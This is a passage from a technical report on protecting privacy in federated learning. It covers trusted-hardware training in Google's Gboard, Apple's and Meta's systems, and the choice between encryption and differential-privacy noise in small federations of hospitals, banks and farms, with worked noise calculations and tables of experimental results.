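The people who run the training can't read the encrypted uploads, but they can see which ones the program uses in each round and the noisy models it releases. Google's reported zCDP values therefore don't rely on privacy amplification by sampling, which works only if the observer doesn't know who took part.

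The paper suggests two ways to hide the selection. The trusted hardware could shuffle the uploads in a way that outsiders can verify, or the program could request more uploads than it needs and secretly use only some of them. With the selection hidden, the same noise would give a lower zCDP against the operator. Neither change would require more phones, although the second would add data to handle in each round.

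The system also lets Google use a proprietary step to prepare each user's data separately before training. Outsiders can't inspect this step, but they can check that the public program clips its output and then adds noise.

### If the hardware leaks

All of this depends on the processor's isolation. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024), the design on which Google's training system builds, does not claim to protect against two kinds of attack that a data centre's operator is well placed to attempt. The first requires physical access to the machine, for example to read the signals between processor and memory. The second uses side channels, in which an attacker infers data from a program's timing, memory use or message sizes.

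Side-channel attacks on this kind of hardware exist. Google uses two types of it, AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. *SEV-Step* (2023) shows that an attacker can halt an AMD SEV-SNP machine after every instruction, which makes side channels much easier to read. The paper uses this technique to attack Linux disk encryption inside a protected machine and to reconstruct sequences of instructions from their timing. It also recommends closer scrutiny of Intel TDX, because TDX isolates programs in a similar way.

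Eichner and colleagues argue that a hardware flaw alone wouldn't expose anyone's data, because someone inside the platform would also have to exploit it. This still gives stronger protection than a server that users have to trust. But a successful attack could reveal more than breaking secure aggregation would, because the protected machines hold decrypted training data. An attacker who broke secure aggregation would obtain only updates and would still have to reconstruct text from them.

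Google's researchers expect more such flaws. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, by Gascón and Raykova (May 2026), combines trusted hardware with encryption. Phones encrypt their values so that the hardware can decrypt only the noisy total, with help from a small committee of phones. Individual values therefore remain encrypted even if the hardware leaks. Each phone sends only one message, apart from occasional service on a committee.

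Google is using this design for statistics about an Android safety feature, not for model training. Extending it to the new Gboard system would be difficult because the hardware has to read each user's data to compute an update. Phones could compute and encrypt the updates themselves, but then they would again have to be online during training, and Google would lose most of its control over the schedule.

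### Apple and Meta

Apple and Meta have also published systems for training on phones. Apple has used federated learning for personalised speech recognition in Siri and for its QuickType keyboard. According to Eichner and colleagues, Apple's phones encrypt their contributions with keys that last only one round, and the server combines them in memory with differential privacy. Apple hasn't released the code for the phones or the server, so users have to trust its description. Daly and colleagues also cite an Apple design in which several servers that don't collude share the aggregation. Relays can hide which phones took part, which would make amplification by sampling possible.

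Meta's Papaya system, published in 2022, also uses trusted hardware, but phones compute their own updates and hide them with random masks. They send the encrypted seeds of these masks to an Intel SGX enclave, an older kind of trusted hardware, which helps the server recover the sum of the updates. The server adds each contribution when it arrives and weights it accordingly, so phones don't have to wait for a whole cohort. Unlike Google's new system, Papaya doesn't let outsiders verify what the server runs.

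| System | What each phone sends | What hides it from the operator | Can outsiders verify the server's program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, 2022 to 2023 | An update | Secure aggregation for two models, otherwise trust in Google | No |
| Smart Text Selection, 2023 | An update with a share of the noise | Secure aggregation | No |
| Gboard, 2026 | Encrypted training data, once | Trusted hardware | Yes |
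| Apple's system | An encrypted contribution | Keys for a single round and aggregation in memory | No |
| Meta's Papaya | A masked update | Masks and trusted hardware | No |

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (2024) and Meta's Private Processing (2025) also protect phone data on servers, but they run already trained language models for tasks such as summarising text and don't train new ones.

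## When do projects with few participants choose cryptography over noise?

A group of 3 to 100 hospitals, banks or firms can rely on cryptography alone if it mainly wants to hide its updates from the server. It also needs noise if partners or people with access to the finished model might try to learn about individual patients or customers. In groups this small, the noise needed to hide a whole institution usually ruins the model, but hiding a single record can take 10,000 times less noise if each institution holds 10,000 records. Published projects have made both choices.

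### The case for cryptography alone

When 10 hospitals train a model with a million parameters, the noise vector needed to hide one hospital's entire contribution is at least 100 times as long as the average update. Secure aggregation and homomorphic encryption hide updates without this noise, and they add little overhead for a few institutions with reliable connections.

Institutions also have particular reason to distrust the server, because their data are often commercially valuable or protected by law. *FLASHE* (2021), which studies federations of 2 to 100 organisations, therefore argues that only the participants should see the updates and the shared model. It calls homomorphic encryption the de facto technique in industry, citing the federated learning platform FATE. If the participants hold the key, the server can't read even the sum of their updates.

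Contracts can protect against some risks that cryptography does not. A bank knows its partners by name and can sue one that misuses the model, but a project with millions of phones cannot do this with its participants. The pharmaceutical companies in the drug-discovery project combined secure aggregation with legal controls. However, a partner can use its own computers to analyse the models it receives, and the others may never find out.

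### What cryptography leaves exposed

Banks that collude can still subtract their own updates from the sum and expose a rival's update. *Differentially Private Secure Multi-Party Computation for Federated Learning in Financial Applications* (Byrd and Polychroniadou, 2020) therefore has each bank add noise to its model weights before masking them.

Colluding rivals then recover only noisy weights. To protect a bank even if all the others collude, its own noise has to be sufficient, so the banks can no longer each add only a share of the noise. Byrd and Polychroniadou tested the protocol in a simulation with real credit card data, and it produced a shared fraud model within 30 rounds.

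The released model also remains unprotected, and contracts between the partners don't bind outsiders who use it.

### Protecting patients instead of hospitals

Noise harms a model much less if it has to hide only one patient rather than a whole hospital. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, argue that individual records are usually the right unit to protect when the participants are institutions. Privacy laws protect the people in the records, and may even require hospitals to disclose that they are taking part. Record-level privacy also lets each institution choose its own ε to suit local rules.

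Lowy and Razaviyayn's definition requires everything a hospital sends to satisfy differential privacy for each of its records. One round has four steps:

1. Each hospital computes a gradient for every patient's record and clips it to length S.
2. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds noise of standard deviation zS to each parameter of the sum.
3. It divides the result by its number of records and sends it to the server.
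4. The server averages the results from all the hospitals.

Suppose 10 hospitals each have 10,000 patients, with one record per patient, and train a model with a million parameters, using S = 1 and z = 1. The table shows the length of the noise vector in the average.

| What the noise hides | Each hospital adds the full noise | Hospitals share the noise through secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| A whole hospital | 316 | 100 |
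| One patient's record | 0.032 | 0.01 |

Each hospital adds a full noise vector with a length of about 1,000. To hide the hospital, it adds this noise to a single update with a length of at most 1. To hide a patient, it adds the same noise to a sum of 10,000 gradients, then divides by 10,000, which reduces the noise to 0.1. Averaging over 10 hospitals then reduces it to 0.032.

For a total privacy loss of ρ = 1 over 100 rounds, z rises to about 7. The record-level noise then has a length of 0.22 if each hospital adds the full amount, while the hospital-level noise has a length of over 2,000. Each hospital can also secretly draw a random sample of its records in each round. This improves privacy even though every hospital always takes part, so the hospitals can reduce the record-level noise further.

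In this example, splitting the noise among the hospitals makes the total only about three times smaller than if each hospital added the full amount. If nine hospitals collude, only a tenth of the intended variance protects the last hospital's patients, whereas full noise from each hospital would still protect them. With record-level privacy, a group with enough data can often tolerate the extra noise.

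The calculation is less favourable for rare diseases. With only 100 patients per hospital, the noise lengths rise to 3.2 without sharing and 1 with sharing. These hospitals may need to train fewer parameters or start from a public model.

Record-level noise also doesn't hide facts about an institution as a whole. If thousands of a bank's records reflect the same lending strategy, a rival may still infer that strategy. The guarantee is also weaker for a patient with several records.

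*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) instead protects whole institutions in banking and healthcare. The stated reason is that the institution is the unit to protect against the server. If the server is the only adversary, encryption can protect institutions without adding noise.

### What theory predicts for a few institutions

By Lowy and Razaviyayn's rule, privacy adds little error if the number of parameters d is below about nε², where n is the number of records per institution. For strongly convex losses and similar data everywhere, their bounds on the excess loss are of order

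1/(nN) + d/(ε²n²N),

where N is the number of institutions. The left-hand term is the ordinary error from limited data, and the other is the error from privacy. Doubling the number of hospitals halves both terms. Doubling the number of patients per hospital halves the ordinary error but divides the privacy error by four.

For 10 hospitals with 10,000 patients each and ε = 1, the ordinary error is 0.00001, ignoring constants. The privacy error is also 0.00001 for a model with 10,000 parameters, but it is 0.001 for a model with a million. The record-level noise in the example may therefore be small compared with the gradients early in training, yet still limit how good a large model can become.

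Later work covers more realistic cases. *Private Non-Convex Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server* (Lowy and Razaviyayn, 2022) comes close to the same rate without assuming convexity or that participants have similar data, if the loss satisfies a version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. The paper also gives algorithms for losses that are neither convex nor smooth. For smooth convex losses, the algorithms of Gao and colleagues need only about as many rounds as training without privacy.

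### Experiments with record-level noise

In a 2021 paper, Lowy and Razaviyayn simulated 25 institutions jointly training a model to tell odd digits from even ones. Each institution held images of only one odd and one even digit. The institutions sent a noisy gradient in every round instead of training locally for several steps. This method was more accurate than federated averaging with noise at most privacy levels, and at ε = 12 and above it also beat federated averaging without noise. Federated averaging probably did poorly because the institutions' data differed so much.

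Lowy and Razaviyayn also divided obesity data among seven institutions, each with patients from only one weight category. Their method beat noisy federated averaging by 10 to 30% at every privacy level. On 1,338 health insurance records, it did about as well as federated averaging without noise once ε reached 2.

Liu and colleagues compared joint training with training alone. Under record-level privacy, an institution that adds its noise locally loses no additional privacy by sharing the result. On a dataset for recognising passing vehicles, training alone worked better when no noise was added, but joint training worked better under strong privacy because averaging cancels part of the noise. Adapting the shared model to local data afterwards helped less than expected, because averaging did not cancel the fresh noise added in that step.

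This comparison assumes that a model an institution trains alone must also be private. A hospital that keeps its model in-house can train alone without noise, so joint training is useful to it only if the joint model is better than that noise-free one.

Liu and colleagues recommend a compromise in which each institution k trains its own model wₖ with the added penalty

(λ/2) · ‖wₖ − w̄‖²,

where w̄ is the average of all the institutions' models. With λ = 0, every institution trains alone, and larger values pull the models together. For the simple task of estimating averages, they prove that the best λ is v/τ². Here v is the variance of each institution's own estimate, including privacy noise, and τ² is the variance between the institutions' true values. The table applies their formulas to 10 institutions with τ² = 1.

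| Variance v of each estimate | Error alone | Error with one shared average | Error with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (weak noise) | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| 4 (strong noise) | 4 | 1.30 | 1.12 |

In tests on four datasets, the penalty method did at least as well as both alternatives except under very strong privacy. But finding a good λ requires several training runs on private data. Liu and colleagues show that trying an average of 10 values of λ can use so much of the privacy budget that the method loses its advantage.

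### What bank projects chose

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) tested record-level noise in payment fraud detection. The researchers, from NVIDIA, J.P. Morgan, BNY, the Royal Bank of Canada and DeepTempo, simulated five banks with 200,000 artificial transactions each. Between 0.5 and 0.6% of the transactions were fraudulent, and each bank saw different types of fraud. The result for banks training alone is from 20 rounds, and the other results are from 100.

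| Training | Record-level privacy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank alone | No noise | 0.643 |
| All banks together | No noise | 0.920 |
| All banks together | ε = 50 | 0.889 |
| All banks together | ε = 10 | 0.879 |
| All banks together | ε = 1 | 0.791 |

Roth and colleagues chose noise to protect against inference attacks on the finished model, and relied on federated learning to keep the raw transactions inside each bank. They left secure aggregation for later, as a way to deal with dishonest participants. But secure aggregation doesn't stop a bank from sending false updates, and it makes false updates harder to detect.

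Even with noise at ε = 1, the banks did better training together than training alone without noise. The setup favours joint training, because each bank lacked examples of some types of fraud, and real banks' data would overlap more. After 20 rounds of joint training without noise, banks reached F1 scores above 0.94 on fraud types missing from their own data.

The noise also reduced accuracy more than the rule d < nε² would suggest for such a small network, which probably had only several thousand parameters. One likely reason is that each bank had only about 1,000 fraudulent transactions, so the useful signal came from far fewer than 200,000 records. The rule also assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have.

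Swift, the bank-owned network for international payment messages, chose cryptography and trusted hardware for a similar project. PYMNTS's *Google Cloud and Swift Partner on AI Model Training* lists secure aggregation and encrypted bank data among the design's components. Google Cloud describes the project as federated learning with confidential computing, which uses trusted hardware. The stated aim was to let banks cooperate without sharing customer information.

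Swift (2025) reported that, in experiments with 13 financial institutions, a model trained on ten million artificial transactions was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions. Neither this trial nor the test by Roth and colleagues shows how well the chosen protection would work on real fraud.

*Keep Compliance in a Pseudonymous World* (2026) cites a privacy-preserving project by Kanamori and colleagues with five Japanese banks, in which joint training on real transactions found fraud that individual banks had missed.

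### What hospital projects chose

Sharma and colleagues compared encryption with noise on Swedish patient data divided among four counties, and chose encryption. The table gives the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a patient who later develops heart disease above one who doesn't.

| Protection | AUC, neural network | AUC, logistic regression | Training time, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
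| None | 0.680 | 0.663 | 10 h 29 min |
| Noise from each county | 0.657 | 0.623 | 17 h 25 min |
| Homomorphic encryption | 0.686 | 0.664 | 17 h 42 min |

With noise, the neural network identified 8% of the patients who developed heart disease, compared with 18% without protection and 19% with encryption. Encryption took 17 minutes longer than noise in this test, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that the accuracy lost to noise mattered more than the extra time. They ran the system across independently managed computers but did not use it in clinical care.

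The comparison puts noise at a disadvantage because each county clipped its finished update and scaled the noise to the clipping bound. This hides a whole county's contribution, although the stated goal was to protect individual records. By Lowy and Razaviyayn's rule, record-level noise at ε = 1 should have barely affected the logistic regression, because it had 11 parameters and every county had over 50,000 training records. The study therefore supports encryption over county-level noise, but not over record-level noise.

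The largest medical imaging federation in these examples trained a model to find the boundaries of glioblastoma, a rare brain cancer (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022, *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*). It had 71 clinical sites, according to *OpenFL*, which describes the software. The sites trained the model together without sharing patient data, to avoid legal, privacy and ownership problems.

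In a smaller pilot, described in *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026), a hospital and two partner hospitals trained a model to predict which patients would be readmitted. Its AUC was 0.83, compared with 0.81 for a model trained at one hospital. The hospital applied differential privacy to summary statistics on its dashboards, adding noise at ε = 2, but this noise doesn't protect the updates or the trained model.

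Experiments on medical images have given mixed results. *Federated learning and differential privacy for medical image analysis* used tissue images to simulate hospitals and found that private federated training performed comparably to training on pooled data. In *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026), the noise each hospital added markedly reduced accuracy, especially under strict privacy, but an adaptive version did 5 to 7 percentage points better than fixed noise.

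### Farms with three and ten participants

Two long-running farm projects show how a small group can use noise without each member adding the full amount. Lei, Abid and colleagues (2026), in *Private Computation Space*, trained one model to outline plants in photographs from three New York sites and another to predict water loss from soil and plants at ten California weather stations. The server added the noise inside trusted hardware. The stated unit of privacy was one image or one day's measurements.

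Higher scores are better in both columns. The image score measures how well the predicted outline overlaps the true one.

| Training | Image score, 3 sites | R², 10 stations |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled data, no noise | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Federated, no noise | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Federated, noise in trusted hardware | 0.71 (ε = 10) | 0.84 (ε = 10.49) |
| Federated, noise from each client | 0.55 (ε = 100) | 0.83 (ε ≈ 63) |
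| Best site alone, no noise | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Worst site alone, no noise | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Lei and colleagues rejected secure multi-party computation, the family of methods that includes secure aggregation, because it needs several rounds of communication and rural connections often fail. They also considered homomorphic encryption too demanding for farm computers. They added noise because trusted hardware doesn't stop the released model from revealing its training data.

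In both projects, the shared model trained with noise was slightly less accurate than the best model trained at a single site, so the site with the best data gained no accuracy, while sites with poor data gained a lot. Noisy training also suffered when participants were missing. The image model needed updates from all three sites at each step. The weather model failed when the server averaged three or fewer updates, but came close to its noise-free accuracy with eight.

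### What survey authors recommend

General comparisons of the methods often favour cryptography. The survey *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) suggests that institutions may prefer homomorphic encryption because noise reduces accuracy. *ESAFL* (2023), which proposes its own encryption scheme, argues that phone users may tolerate this loss but institutions have serious concerns about it. Both arguments apply much more strongly to noise that hides a whole institution than to noise that hides one of its many records.

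*ESAFL* also describes secure aggregation as unsuitable for institutions, partly because clients have to wait for one another. Waiting is less of a problem for a few institutions with reliable connections. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) uses secure aggregation for institutions with brain recordings, and includes a way to recover from dropouts.

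Gorkhali and Shrestha (2026), in *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare*, recommend secure aggregation as the practical baseline for hospitals, with differential privacy added where an organisation needs a formal guarantee. They base this advice on a literature review and call for tests in real hospital networks. *Differentially private cross-silo federated learning* (2020) shows that combining the two is feasible. Its method trained neural networks with homomorphic encryption and shared noise in reasonable time, and random projections extended it to larger models with a modest loss of accuracy.

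### Choosing by adversary, group size and unit of privacy

In the table, "tested" marks choices based on an experiment with a group of about that size, and "calculated" marks choices based only on the noise lengths or protocol overhead.

| Adversary | What must stay private | 3 to 10 participants | 11 to 100 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server alone | An institution's update and the records behind it | Homomorphic encryption with a key that only the clients hold (tested with four counties) | The same, or secure aggregation if the server may see the sum (calculated) |
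| Other participants, possibly colluding with the server | A single record | Full record-level noise from each institution (tested with five simulated banks) | The same (tested with 25 simulated institutions) |
| Other participants | Everything about one institution | Contracts, or no joint training (calculated) | Institution-level noise, with a large loss of accuracy (tested with 100 simulated clients) |
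| Outside readers of the finished model | A single record | Record-level noise added in trusted hardware, if the shared model still beats training alone (tested with three sites and ten stations) | Record-level noise shared through secure aggregation (tested on decision trees with up to 100 clients) |
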